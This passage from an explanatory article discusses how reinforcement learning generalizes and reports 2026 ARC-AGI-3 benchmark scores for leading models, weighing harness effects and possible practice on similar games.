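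Rewarding a successful move can also strengthen a more general habit, at least in the small puzzle world. Most runs that learned to switch did so with all nine pairs of tools that the researchers tested. In one run, the model learned to switch on a pair for which it had never tried the alternative during reinforcement learning.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to versions of a model saved before pretraining had finished, and found that they then solved more problems, whether they had one attempt or 32. The paper suggests that models discover less when they have already studied worked solutions to the same problems. If so, some of the evidence that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities may be due to when developers use it.

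### Learning unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests players with small interactive games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning, and plan how to win. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a preview with six games, each with 8 to 10 levels, and each level introduced something new. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says the scoring is meant to compare how efficiently people and machines use their actions, which fits Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency in learning.

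People can solve all the games. The Foundation's own reports, including *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), give these as the best scores for leading models:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

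The two September scores come from the same day, so the difference between them isn't progress over time. Both set-ups use software that connects the model to the game. The second also uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's *context*, the record of earlier events it can use when choosing its next action. The standard set-up is the same for every company's models, so its score of 62.7% is the fairer one to compare with the earlier scores. No higher score with the standard set-up seems to have appeared by early October.

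The gap between the two scores resembles the difference between AlphaZero's network alone and AlphaZero with search. GPT-6 Astra's ability at these games depends on how the surrounding software handles its record of play, as well as on its training.

Even the lower figure is impressive. AlphaZero's developers had to give it the rules of each game and train a new network on millions of games, whereas GPT-6 Astra can work out many unfamiliar games while playing them. But GPT-6 Astra already had broad abilities from its earlier training, so its score doesn't show that practice at games would have produced that breadth, which is the question at issue with AlphaZero.

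The score also doesn't show how much the model had practised on similar games. Hiding the test games prevents it from memorising their solutions, but developers can still train it on many similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) acknowledges that earlier versions of the test became vulnerable as developers expanded their training data to target them, and says its designers emphasised novelty for this reason. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months could reflect a better general ability to learn, more practice on similar games, or both.
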